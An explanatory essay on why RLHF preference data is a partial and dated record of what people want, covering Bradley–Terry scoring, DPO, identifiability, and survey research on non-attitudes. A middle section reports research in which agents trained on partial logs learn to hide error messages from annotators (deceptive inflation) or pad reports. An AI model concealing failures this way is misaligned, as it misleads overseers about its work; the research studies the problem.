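# Why preference data is a partial and dated record of what people want

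## How human judgments become a training target

Preference data is a record of people's judgments about the outputs of a machine learning system. Usually, a person reads two answers to the same question and marks the better one. The companies that build large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, collect these judgments in large numbers and train their models on them. People often call this "learning human preferences". Whether that overstates what the models learn depends on what the data contains, which depends on how the companies collect it.

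Engineers first train a language model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in very large collections of text. This stage, called pre-training, produces a system that continues documents. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026), a researcher who has trained many such models at Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI, describes giving a pre-trained model, Llama 3.1 405B, the opening of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model supplied George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model that had undergone further training, known as post-training, gave only the name and the dates of his two terms.

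Some post-training can rely on right answers, as in arithmetic. No formula defines a kind tone or a good short poem, but people can often tell which of two poems is better even if they couldn't write either. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such judgments to train language models. Developers collect comparisons, train a second model to predict them, and then train the language model to produce responses that the second model scores highly. Christiano and colleagues showed in 2017 that this approach worked for agents playing Atari games, and OpenAI's InstructGPT made it the standard method for language models in 2022.

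### One comparison, step by step

Lambert gives the example of a user who writes that she has to give a presentation tomorrow and is panicking, and offers two possible answers. Answer A bluntly tells her that she will be fine and should practise her slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. Answer B acknowledges her stress, suggests that she rehearse once quickly and choose one or two main points, and then gives her permission to rest.

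An annotator, a person whose judgments become training data, reads both answers. He is probably a paid worker, and he has no presentation to give. He also has instructions that the developer and the company supplying the annotators agreed on beforehand, down to priorities and corner cases. In *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies his book, Lambert says OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT ran to several pages on how to rank answers for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness.

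The annotator then enters a judgment. In an early interface from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, he would have used an eight-point scale that ran from one answer being far better to the other being far better. The scale had no midpoint, so he had to lean one way. Lambert explains in *Preference Data* that the researchers then reduced the eight grades to a binary label for training, with one answer chosen and the other rejected. A slight leaning towards B and a strong conviction that B is better produce the same label.

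Engineers train the reward model on many thousands of labels. They usually take a copy of the language model and add a small output layer, so that it returns a single number for any prompt and answer. OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts to train InstructGPT's reward model.

The last stage is optimisation. The language model writes answers to a further set of prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores each complete answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The algorithm tries to increase

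expected reward − β × (distance from the starting model),

where the distance is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty the model may drift into text that scores well and reads badly.

Annotators take no part in this stage. Each of their labels is now a small part of the training target, the quantity the system is trained to increase, and the reward model scores answers that no annotator has read.

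### From choices to scores

To turn choices into numbers, developers mostly use a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each item has a hidden strength p, and the chance that a judge picks A over B is p_A/(p_A + p_B). If each strength is the exponential of a score r, the formula becomes

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

Only the difference between the scores matters. Adding five to every score leaves the differences the same, so a score of 2.3 has no meaning on its own.

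For each label, the reward model's loss (the quantity that its training reduces) is

loss = −ln[1/(1 + exp(−(r_chosen − r_rejected)))].

The loss is small when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one and large when it scores below. Minimizing the average loss over all labels means finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable.

Suppose annotators compare the two answers to the nervous speaker a hundred times and choose B 75 times. Setting the probability of B to 0.75 gives exp(−gap) = 1/3, so B must score ln 3, or about 1.10, above A. At that gap, each label for B adds 0.29 to the loss and each label for A adds 1.39, for an average of 0.56. The average would be 0.69 with equal scores and 0.63 with a gap of 2, so the gap of 1.10 fits best. The gap reflects how often people chose B. It would be the same whether three quarters of the annotators were sure of B and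 the rest sure of A, or every annotator wavered and picked B three times in four.

Real datasets seldom hold a hundred labels for one pair, so the reward model has to learn from many different pairs which features of the text predict people's choices. Lambert makes the fairly modest claim that the Bradley–Terry form is a useful approximation that often gives good results in RLHF.

Many developers skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in May 2023, starts from the same goal of maximising reward minus penalty. For any reward, the best language model's probability for each answer is the starting model's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives β × ln(probability under the best model/probability under the starting model), plus a term that depends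 only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. The language model's own probabilities can then replace the scores in the loss above, which reduces two rounds of training to one. DPO still relies on the labels and on the assumption about how choices relate to scores, so *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), a study of what annotators' judgments are for, extends almost all of its analysis to DPO.

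### Four things called a preference

What does the label record? "Preference" is an ordinary word with several meanings, and the nervous speaker's case pulls four of them apart.

Preference data can record choices or stated judgments. A user makes a choice when she sees two answers, clicks on one and follows it. OpenAI has sometimes shown ChatGPT users two answers side by side and collected choices of roughly this kind. A person gives a stated judgment when she is asked to compare two answers and says which is better. Paid annotators give stated judgments on behalf of a user they have to imagine.

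An all-things-considered comparison is the ranking the speaker would reach if she had the relevant facts and weighed everything that matters to her. She might prefer the blunt answer because she knows that sympathy makes her dwell on her nerves. What is good for her is a separate question, because she can be mistaken about it even after careful thought. If she loses an hour's sleep to the late rehearsal and speaks worse as a result, B was the worse answer for her, regardless of what she clicked, said or concluded.

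Economists know part of this problem well. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, cite Amartya Sen's 1973 work on the gap between choosing something and judging it better. The gap hardly matters for much everyday use. If someone asks for a spelling correction, for example, all four senses will nearly always agree. But the data records only that annotators judged B better. It is an inference that people want B, and a further inference that B serves them well.

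### Missing information and incomplete preferences

A partial record of preferences can be confused with incomplete preferences, a term from decision theory. A person's preferences are complete if, for any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are incomplete if, for some pair, she neither prefers one option nor regards the two as equally good, perhaps because the options serve values that share no common scale. Completeness is one of the four axioms, along with transitivity, continuity and independence, in the theorem that von Neumann and Morgenstern published in the 1940s. The theorem shows that a single utility function can represent any preferences that meet these axioms, and it is the usual justification for giving preferences a single number.

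Lambert claims in his lecture that essentially none of these conditions holds in RLHF, because preferences drift, depend on framing, can be circular when the options are complex, and have many dimensions. These reasons count against stability and transitivity more than against completeness. Separate evidence is needed to show that people have no ranking between some options.

A preference label can omit information that the annotator has. He may know why he favours B, how strongly, and for what sort of user, but the label records none of this. A developer can recover some of it by asking more questions. If the annotator has no ranking, however, no amount of questioning will recover one, and a forced choice will still produce a label that looks like all the others. A "tie" button, which the public comparison site Arena offers, helps somewhat, but it doesn't distinguish being indifferent from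 having no ranking.

The charge that preference data is partial rests on missing information. It would hold even if everybody's preferences were complete.

### What the phrase "learning human preferences" adds

Preference data is a partial record because a label keeps only a fragment of what the annotator thought about the two answers, and even less of what a user in the situation would have thought. It is also dated, because the annotator judged on a particular day and in a particular setting, yet training later uses the judgment as if it still held.

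Even a sincere and careful label can be partial and dated. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) makes the stronger claim that annotators' responses often represent no genuine preference at all, but the two claims here do not depend on that.

If they are right, a reward model predicts which of two answers certain annotators would pick, under certain instructions, at about the time they worked. That prediction is useful, but the phrase "learning human preferences" implies more. It extends the labels to considerations the annotators left out or had no way to record, to dates after they stopped work, and usually to other people. Any of these extensions may be sound for a given kind of question, but each needs an argument, and the phrase obscures that need.

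Developers do treat preference data as perishable, though for a different reason. Lambert explains that comparisons work best when the answers come from the model in training or a closely related one, because each model writes differently. A contract of about $500,000 might bring weekly batches over six weeks, and data that does not fit the training pipeline when it arrives often goes stale because the labelled answers no longer resemble the ones the model now gives. Buying new comparisons fixes that mismatch, but it does not show whether last year's annotators would still make the same choices.

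### The premises that Lambert, Gilbert and Zick found

Lambert and colleagues made an early, explicit version of this argument in 2023 by tracing two histories that meet in RLHF. One is the idea that human wants can be weighed and measured, which runs from the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662 through Bentham and Ramsey to von Neumann and Morgenstern. The other is the mathematics of optimisation, which passed from control theory into reinforcement learning. In control problems, an engineer can usually state the goal exactly, such as using the least energy over a run, and the same action in the same state always earns the same reward. RLHF adopted the optimisation methods without those conditions.

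The paper distinguishes assumptions, which scholars have stated and defended, from presumptions, which practitioners rely on without stating them. The assumptions include that human preferences exist, that all of them can be quantified, and that a higher reward means better behaviour. Several presumptions concern how complete the record is: that pairwise comparisons can serve as a basis for human values, that one model can represent many users by aggregating their preferences, that training extracts preferences uniformly, and that the model's only preferences come from the data collected for the purpose. Another presumption is that a reward function remains just as effective an optimisation target when users' preferences shift over time and between contexts.

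They draw their reasons for doubting this last premise from other fields and from the labelling work itself. Philosophers and economists have written at length about changing preferences. Screen layout influences what people choose. An annotator's standards may shift over many examples in a row, but the training procedure treats each label as independent of the others. These reasons make the premise doubtful but don't show how wrong it is. The paper contains no experiment and leaves the effect of repetitive labelling as an open question. Its contribution is to identify a premise that the practice depends on and that should be tested.

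Lambert and colleagues use the name "reward model" because the model serves as a target for optimisation, not because they take it for an accurate representation of human values. This distinction gives defenders of RLHF their best reply, which is that a target need not be accurate if training on it yields systems that people find more helpful. Lambert's 2026 textbook presents RLHF as a stage that developers of strong models cannot easily do without. But anyone who relies on this reply can claim only that people tend to like the results, not that the model has learned what people want. Reward models are also not very accurate predictors. Work published between 2020 and 2022 found that they agreed with human labels in roughly 60 to 75% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. Some of the shortfall presumably comes from annotators who disagree with one another.

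Leike and colleagues wrote in 2018 that their approach to reward modelling was agnostic about ethical paradigms and users' preferences, "provided we can supply enough feedback". This treats gaps in the record as a matter of quantity. More labels, and richer ones, do fill gaps, so the argument has some force against the claim that preference data is partial. It has much less force against the claim that the data is dated, because collecting ten times as many labels in one month would still only record preferences from that month.

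### The place of human labels in 2026

The argument matters more if training still relies heavily on people's comparisons. Those comparisons were central to the InstructGPT recipe. The September 2026 edition of Lambert's textbook describes RLHF as one of several parts of post-training, and two other sources of reward have developed alongside it.

One other training signal comes from automatic checks. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program tests whether a mathematical answer is right or whether code runs correctly, and the model trains on the result. Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024 with its full training recipe, used about a million preference pairs and only about 10,000 prompts with verifiable rewards. DeepSeek R1, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, relied first on large-scale training on reasoning problems and used reward models for general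 preferences only in a final mixed stage. Reinforcement learning has since taken up a growing share of the computing power used to train leading models. The objections to preference data do not apply where a program can check the answer, because nobody compares responses.

The other source is AI feedback, in which a language model does the comparing. The first large documented case was Anthropic's Constitutional AI, where a model picks the better answer using principles written by people. Much of the appeal is cost. Lambert puts a human comparison at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and an AI comparison at less than a cent. The risk is bias. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines AI labels as biased wherever the AI judge's probability of preferring the first of two answers differs from a human's. Lambert's rule of thumb is that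 human labels are noisy with little bias, and AI labels are the reverse. Because these AI labels stand in for human ones, they can be expected to inherit the limits of a human record and add the judge's own biases.

Nobody outside the companies knows the exact balance of human and AI comparisons used to train the latest models; Lambert calls it "unknown". He reports that academic studies find AI comparisons about as good as human ones for training, but that the leading laboratories still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), a study of how preferences differ between people, says most providers depend heavily on RLHF and reveal little about the process. This is compatible with Lambert's account, because human comparisons could make up a small share of the computation and still strongly affect tone, tact and what a model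 declines to do.

Reports on major models virtually stopped describing annotators' backgrounds or training after 2022, according to an analysis by Chalkidis cited in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025). *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review that found most of the major RLHF papers omit how often annotators agree with one another when describing their methods. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The largest recent releases of human comparisons are NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, but outsiders cannot tell how such a document is turned into instructions for annotators or whether the trained model follows them.

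Public knowledge of how annotators judge comes mostly from open datasets and academic experiments. It is reasonable to guess that the same patterns hold in commercial data, but outsiders currently cannot check this.

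## What one comparison leaves out

Suppose the annotator who compares the two answers to the nervous speaker is careful, knows what he prefers and would make the same choice next month. If he picks B, his label still leaves out most of what he thinks about the two answers.

The comparison omits the rater's reasons. He may like B because it gives the speaker something definite to do, and find its sympathetic opening a little cloying. The reward model has to infer from other pairs which feature led to his choice, and if sympathy and practical advice usually appear together in the data, the labels don't show which one mattered to him. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) call preference a "thin" concept because it only ranks one option above another, whereas "thick" concepts such as beauty, humour and health also describe the thing they rate. They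 worry that a system that lacks a person's reasons is unlikely to extend her preferences to unfamiliar options in ways she would endorse.

The label also omits the purpose the annotator assumed. One user might send the speaker's message because she wants to calm down, and another because she wants help with her slides. The annotator had to guess, and a colleague who guessed differently could choose A even if they agreed about everything else. The purpose is part of the label's hidden context, which is anything that affects a label but isn't recorded with it.

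Choosing B also doesn't mean that B is good. He may find both answers acceptable, or both poor because neither asks how long the talk is. The label is the same either way, and it records nothing about a better answer he never saw.

Asking the annotator more questions could recover much of what one comparison leaves out, including how strongly he holds his view. Other information is lost when the Bradley–Terry model turns his choices into scores, and collecting more labels of the same kind does not recover it.

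### Scores that no comparison can settle

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, and annotators normally compare answers to the same prompt. Take a reward function r(x, y), where x is the prompt and y the answer, and add any quantity f(x) that depends on the prompt alone. Then

[r(x, B) + f(x)] − [r(x, A) + f(x)] = r(x, B) − r(x, A),

and every predicted choice stays the same. Because f can differ from prompt to prompt, the labels leave open whether the worst answer to one question is better than the best answer to another. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, since f cancels out of each one.

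A quantity is only partially identifiable if several values would remain possible even with unlimited data. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what different kinds of data leave undetermined about a reward function. In their idealised setting, people can compare any two complete courses of behaviour as often as the researcher likes. If people's errors follow the assumed pattern exactly, these comparisons determine the total reward of each course, except for one unknown constant added to all of them. If people compare only answers to the same prompt, there is a separate unknown constant for each prompt.

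This ambiguity can be harmless. Rafailov and colleagues prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that reward functions which differ only by an amount f(x), which depends on the prompt x and not on the answer, also lead to the same optimal policy, the rule by which the model produces answers. The model receives f(x) whatever it writes, so f(x) gives it no reason to prefer one answer to another. Skalse and colleagues argue more generally that ambiguity does no harm if every reward function that fits the data gives the same result in the intended use, as is the case for many uses.

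Picking among answers to one prompt passes that test, but some other uses fail it. Suppose a company lets a chatbot reply only when its answer scores above 2 and otherwise passes the customer to a member of staff. Whether an answer scores above 2 depends on f(x), which no label constrains. Adding up such scores over a long conversation is also a problem, because the model's early replies influence what the user asks next. The model could raise its total by steering the user towards prompts with a high f(x).

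Preference data also leaves out answers that nobody compared. In the setting of Skalse and colleagues, the reward is completely unconstrained for anything that never occurs in the compared behaviour. If the situations a system encounters in use are very different from those in its training, the learned reward there depends mostly on how the learning algorithm happens to generalise. Skalse and colleagues also prove the stronger result that a change in how actions lead to outcomes can leave the reward essentially unconstrained even in familiar situations, although this relies on letting the reward depend on the outcome of each action. Real reward models do generalise to answers outside their training data, often usefully, but the support for the scores they give these answers comes from the learning algorithm and from testing, since no annotator judged them.

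### Consistency read as importance

Even within a single prompt, inferring the size of a preference from choices requires a strong assumption. If an annotator never makes a mistake, his choices reveal only the order of his preferences. In theory, if he makes fewer mistakes as the gap between two answers widens, his error rate also indicates the size of the gap. Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends on the errors having the precise form that the Bradley–Terry model gives them, and that it fails for many other kinds of error.

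Consider someone who judges two sorts of pairs. The first are emails that differ only in length, and he picks the shorter one 95 times in 100. The others are instructions for taking a medicine, identical except that one contains a wrong dosage. He picks the correct dosage 75 times in 100, because the error is hard to spot. The fitted gaps are

short over long email: ln(95/5) = ln 19 ≈ 2.94
correct over wrong dosage: ln(75/25) = ln 3 ≈ 1.10.

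On this scale, brevity is worth more than two and a half times as much as the right dose, though he would say the opposite if asked. The scores reflect how reliably he notices each difference. With a reference book, he might pick the correct dose 99 times in 100, which would raise the dose gap to 4.60 even though he cares about the dose exactly as much as before.

The mistake matters when a comparison involves both features. Suppose a reward model adds their effects and has to compare a short email containing the wrong dosage with a longer one containing the right dosage. The short email scores higher by 2.94 − 1.10 = 1.84, so the model predicts that people will choose it about 86% of the time. Labels on pairs of this kind could correct the prediction, but only if the developer thought to collect them and the annotators caught the error.

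The sizes matter even without such a conflict. With the KL penalty in place, the best attainable model multiplies the starting odds of one answer over another by exp(gap/β). If the two answers start out equally likely and β is 1, the trained model writes the shorter email 95% of the time and the correct dosage 75% of the time, matching the annotator's error rate. With β at 0.5, the figures are 99.7% and 90%, so needless length almost vanishes but one set of dosage instructions in ten is still wrong. A weaker penalty would push both figures towards 100%, because the better answer has the higher reward in both cases, but it would also let the model drift further from its starting point on everything else.

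*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) makes the same objection, that two improvements can produce identical choice frequencies and differ vastly in importance. It adds the practical objection that estimating a frequency requires repeated judgments of the same pair, while real datasets usually contain only one comparison per pair. People in the study also said directly how much better one answer was than another, and values inferred through the Bradley–Terry model predicted their replies poorly.

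Comparisons can be statistically better than numerical ratings. A comparison provides only one bit of information, whereas a rating on a slider can take a hundred values, but people's ratings are noisier. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) tested both methods on crowdsourced tasks and reports that comparisons gave more accurate estimates when their noise was low enough. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) derives conditions for preferring each method, which depend on how noisy the two kinds of answer are, not on the number of items or judgments. This is a sound reason to collect comparisons when the aim is to estimate a score that governs people's choices in the assumed way. It doesn't help with the dosage, where the choices depend partly on something other than the score.

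### Why choices need a theory of mistakes

A developer could not tell from the labels alone that the 25 wrong choices about dosage were slips. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show why in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns what she wants into what she does and contains all her biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour that the two produce together.

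"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves that any reward function is compatible with a person's behaviour, even if the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. For any behaviour, there is a possible planner (a way of turning rewards into choices) that produces that behaviour regardless of the reward, so every reward function fits when paired with it. Other pairs can also explain the same behaviour. An annotator who always picks B may want B and choose well, want A and choose as badly as possible, or want nothing and pick B out of a habit of pressing the right-hand button.

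Preferring the simplest explanation does not solve this problem, and most of the paper is about why. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. A program for a sensible account of someone's wants and failings needs only a few extra symbols to reverse both, so that she wants the opposite and tends to act against what she wants. The reversed account fits the same behaviour. The explanation on which she wants nothing is probably shorter than either, because a realistic account of human biases is long. Armstrong and Mindermann present these claims as semi-formal, because the length of a program depends on the programming language and the argument assumes a "reasonable" one. They conclude that an observer must make some assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and that no amount of behaviour can supply them.

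It is reasonable to assume that annotators aren't trying to pick the worse answer. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about when somebody is being irrational, which suggests that they share the necessary assumptions. So the theorem doesn't rule out learning from choices, but it does show that choices can't reveal preferences without such assumptions. The Bradley–Terry model, for example, assumes that people make mistakes more often when two answers are close in value, which is a poor assumption wherever an important difference is hard to see.

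A better approach may be to model people as making sensible use of limited time and attention, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest. This approach, known as resource rationality, gives more weight to decisions that someone has thought about for longer. In the medicine example, it would explain the wrong choices as a failure to check every figure. They think it could avoid the problem with relying on simplicity. But to apply it, a developer would want to know how long the annotator spent and what he looked up, and an ordinary label doesn't include that information.

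### Judging from a partial view

The annotator could at least see the wrong dosage on the page, but when a system acts on a computer, the annotator may never see much of what matters. For example, ChatGPT users who rate an answer with a thumbs up or down do not see the web pages that the model read before writing it. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse the effects of training a model on such judgments in *When Your AIs Deceive You*.

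A very capable annotator who sees only part of what happened would form a belief about the whole from that part, work out the expected value of the behaviour under that belief, and choose between two cases according to the Bradley–Terry model. Training on her choices would then increase how good the behaviour looks to her given what she believes, which may differ from its actual value.

In Lang and colleagues' main example, an agent has to install two pieces of graphics software, and an annotator reads the log. If the second installation fails, the log shows an error message unless the agent has added a short command that discards error messages. When the log contains nothing about the second installation, the annotator has to guess whether the agent skipped it or concealed a failure. If she usually assumes the agent skipped it, a concealed failure looks better to her than a visible one,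 and training favours the command that conceals errors. The researchers call this deceptive inflation. On average, she overestimates the trained policy by more than she would overestimate the truly best policy, so the trained policy looks better to her.

An annotator's suspicion can also do harm. In another example, a successful installation leaves no trace in the log unless the agent turns on a long report, which the annotator would prefer not to read. If she assumes that no trace means the agent did nothing, it learns to print the report every time. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification. The agent keeps her from underestimating it, but the work itself suffers. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends his whole weekly hour with his supervisor accounting for the past week and leaves no time to plan the next.

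They then prove that the examples are typical. If the same events always produce the same observations, then whenever training on the annotator's judgments favours a suboptimal policy over a truly optimal one, the favoured policy must exhibit deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The result covers DPO as well as RLHF with a separate reward model.

A developer can partly correct for what the annotator was unable to see. If the second installation succeeds, the log looks the same whether or not the agent had suppressed errors, so no comparison can separate the value of a success with error messages left on from the value of one with them switched off. Even if the developer knew the annotator's beliefs exactly, a reward function that rates the suppressed version absurdly high would fit every label. In the example with the long report, by contrast, the comparisons contain enough information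 to recover the true values. Lang and colleagues tried the correction on four small simulated cases. Ordinary training found the best policy in none of them. The corrected version found it in three, but they attributed one of those successes to luck because their theory predicted that the ambiguity would remain.

These problems are deliberately tiny, and the researchers specified the simulated annotator's beliefs themselves. Beliefs about a real agent's work would be much harder to write down, though Lang and colleagues show that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values when no ambiguity remains. Paying some annotators to inspect the full record of what an agent did seems a more direct remedy, and Lang and colleagues mention a proposal to mix these expensive judgments with cheap ones based on partial records.

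### Changing the annotators to fit the model

Lang and colleagues adjust the mathematics to suit the annotator. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues took the opposite approach in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They tested whether people could be influenced to choose the way the mathematics already assumes.

The participants first learned a simple game in which a delivery vehicle moves around a grid, losing a point for each move, gaining one for each coin and earning 50 for reaching its destination. Everyone therefore knew the true reward, and the researchers could check whether an algorithm recovered it. Participants then compared pairs of short stretches of driving. They could reasonably judge each stretch by the points gained during it, which the researchers call partial return and which most RLHF work assumes. They could also judge it by how far the driving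 departs from the best possible driving, which the researchers call regret. A vehicle that collects coins while moving away from its destination can have the higher partial return and still be driving badly.

The first experiment had three groups of about 40 people each. One group saw the points for each stretch on the screen, another saw the regret, and a comparison group saw neither. The first two groups were not told to use the figures, but each group's choices fitted the corresponding model better than the comparison group's did. A real developer could not copy this, because displaying the figures requires already knowing the reward.

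The second experiment taught people to calculate either regret or partial return, with ten people in each group. Their choices again moved clearly towards the model they had learned. The reward functions learned from those choices improved for regret but got worse for partial return. When the researchers taught people in one game and collected their judgments in another, people still counted points but no longer estimated regret. The researchers suspect that working out regret and then learning a new game tired people. They also found that untrained people already judge by something close to regret, which leaves less room for improvement.

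In a third experiment the researchers changed only the question. The comparison group saw "Which path do you prefer?", and the other two groups saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Each group had nine people. The effects were small, and only the question about immediate outcomes produced a statistically significant shift. A follow-up added an element of chance to the game and asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" The researchers designed this question to encourage judgments based on expected future points. It moved people significantly towards regret instead.

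In most of the experimental conditions, the learned reward functions produced near-optimal driving more often when people's choices had moved closer to the assumed model. This helps anyone who has to train on comparisons, and changing a question takes almost no effort. The gain should be greatest for systems that carry out long tasks, because most training of language models compares single answers, where the distinction between partial return and regret largely disappears.

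All the groups knew the same scoring rules and had the same goal in the game, but they gave different labels depending on what the researchers showed them, taught them or asked them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge that human feedback reflects the interface as well as the person's underlying preferences. They could tell which labels were better because they had written the game's scoring rules. A company that trains annotators to judge chat answers by a rule it has chosen will get more consistent labels, but it has no scoring rules to check them against.

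The interventions also don't recover the information that a single label omits. The researchers excluded every pair for which someone answered "can't tell", and no group recorded its reasons. The researchers do suggest collecting separate sets of labels under different questions, since each captures something that the other misses. For example, a winning lottery ticket has a better outcome than a losing one, but buying either was a bad decision, and one label cannot record both judgments.

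### Values without an exchange rate

All these repairs suppose that a person has a true score for each option, which better data or better assumptions would reveal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people don't always have one. Their example is someone choosing between staying in a democratic country, where she runs a severe risk of poverty, and emigrating to one that offers material security but no political freedom. Even after careful thought, her preferences may be incomplete, because she does not trade freedom against security.

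Giving the two options equal scores would misrepresent her position. If staying became slightly better, say by a hundred pounds a year, she would very likely be as undecided as before, but if the options had been exactly equal, she should now prefer to stay. For any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal, and neither case describes her preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments by Cettolin and Riedl (2019) and by Nielsen and Rigotti (2023) as evidence that real people have gaps of this kind in their preferences. They conclude that a utility function, which gives each option a single number, can only approximate what people prefer.

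The best reply is that a developer may need only an approximation. An assistant has to write something, and the score only has to guide what it writes. If the user ranks neither option above the other, neither recommendation goes against her ranking, and a score that slightly favors one does her no obvious wrong. The assistant could also explain what is at stake without recommending either option, and annotators could score that answer above both recommendations. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues grant part of this. They say utility functions are useful because they are compact, while a list of all a person's comparisons would be impossibly long and would give little guidance in a new situation.

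A single score seems able to represent the trade-offs in most of what people ask of a chat assistant, such as giving up some politeness for a shorter email. The case for a single score is weaker when the score has to extend beyond the choices that produced it. Suppose annotators who must choose between the two countries favour emigrating for security 60 times in 100. The Bradley–Terry model turns that into a score gap of 0.41, and a reward model may then apply the implied trade-off between money and political freedom to other amounts of money and other freedoms that nobody compared.

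A single score also gives an assistant no way to recognise a hard choice. Two answers can score almost the same when a user likes two fonts equally, but also in the decision about emigrating, where an assistant ought to ask some questions before it recommends anything. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would like systems to use representations that make hard choices visible, such as a separate score for each value or a range in place of one number.

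## Whether an annotator's answer expresses a preference

The annotator comparing the nervous speaker's two answers may have no preference between them. He may click on B just to get to the next item.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, think developers have their priorities backwards, because they keep refining how they combine labels but seldom check whether the labels express preferences. Much of the argument comes from survey researchers and psychologists, who have worked on the same problem for sixty years.

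### Answers from people with no opinion

A non-attitude is an answer from someone who holds no view on the question. The idea goes back to *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), in which the political scientist Philip Converse reported on a panel of American voters. Interviewers asked the same people the same policy questions several times over four years, usually about two years apart. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin. Converse estimated from voting records that 18 in 20 members of Congress would have stayed on the same side.

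People change their minds, so low agreement between their answers doesn't alone show that they had no opinion. Converse relied more on the pattern of the changes. If opinions drift, a person's second answer should predict her third better than her first does, because less time has passed. In general, the first and second answers predicted the third equally well.

He explained this with a model in which some people have a fixed opinion and everyone else answers at random. If a share s have a fixed opinion, the share who take the same side twice is

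s + (1 − s)/2.

Setting this to 0.65 gives s = 0.30, so on a typical question 30% would have an opinion and 70% would be guessing. A quarter of the guessers, or 17.5% of the whole panel, would take the same side three times in a row by chance, and they would make up more than a third of the people who never switched. Labels that record a choice between two answers have the same problem, since an annotator who tosses a coin will repeat his choice half the time.

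The model fitted one question almost perfectly, on whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electricity. It fitted the others less well, which Converse attributed to a small group who had really changed sides. To check whether the questions were simply bad, he looked at people who had raised a topic unprompted elsewhere in the interview. Their answers on that topic were much steadier, nearly as stable as party loyalty, so the questions worked for people who had an opinion to report. Later researchers have disputed how much of the instability was measurement error, and Kinder (2006), in *Belief systems today*, suggests paying at least as much attention to attitudes that people hold with conviction.

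Annotators have an easier task than Converse's voters, who were asked about issues such as federal housing, because annotators can see both answers and need no prior position. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this and expect many labels to reflect stable preferences, particularly where one answer is clearly better. They expect more problems when annotators judge political neutrality, emotional support or harm. Survey research suggests that people without an opinion still answer because they want to be cooperative or don't want to look ignorant. When a survey adds a "don't know" option, the distribution of answers changes a great deal.

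Random answers have a limited effect on an average. Suppose 40 annotators in 100 favour B and the other 60 have no view and toss a coin. B then gets about 70 choices, and the Bradley–Terry model scores B ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 higher than A. The model correctly ranks B above A, but the size of the gap doesn't show how many annotators had a view.

### Preferences formed while answering

People often have no settled view until someone asks, and then they work one out. Paul Slovic called this the construction of preference in a 1995 article of that name. Without a complete ranking in their heads, people build an answer from whatever seems relevant at the time.

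The best-known evidence is an experiment on gambling that Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published in 1971. Many people choose a bet that will very probably win a small sum over one with a slim chance of a large sum, yet put a higher price on the second bet. They pay more attention to the size of the prize when setting a price, and to the chance of winning when choosing. If people already had a ranking of the two bets, both methods should reveal it. People also respond differently to a "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate", which are the same fact.

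People who rate language models may also judge them by different qualities from the ones they say they care about. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, asked 1,500 people how much they cared about qualities such as factual accuracy and creativity. They then talked to several models and said which of those qualities had decided their favourite. These answers correlated only weakly with their earlier ones. Kirk and colleagues caution that the topics, the models or the task design could account for this.

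The political scientist John Zaller proposed that a person holds many considerations on a topic, some favoring each side, and answers from the few that come to mind. A careful and sincere annotator may find B's sympathy cloying after reading three gushing replies, but welcome it after reading three curt ones.

A defender of preference data can accept all this and still say that if the annotator picks B in 75% of contexts, he has a weak preference for B, which the Bradley–Terry model represents with the gap of 1.10 worked out earlier. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this reading is often right and that training on such labels can be defensible. They object that the choice rate looks the same when the variation comes from something a model shouldn't learn, such as the order in which the answers appeared.

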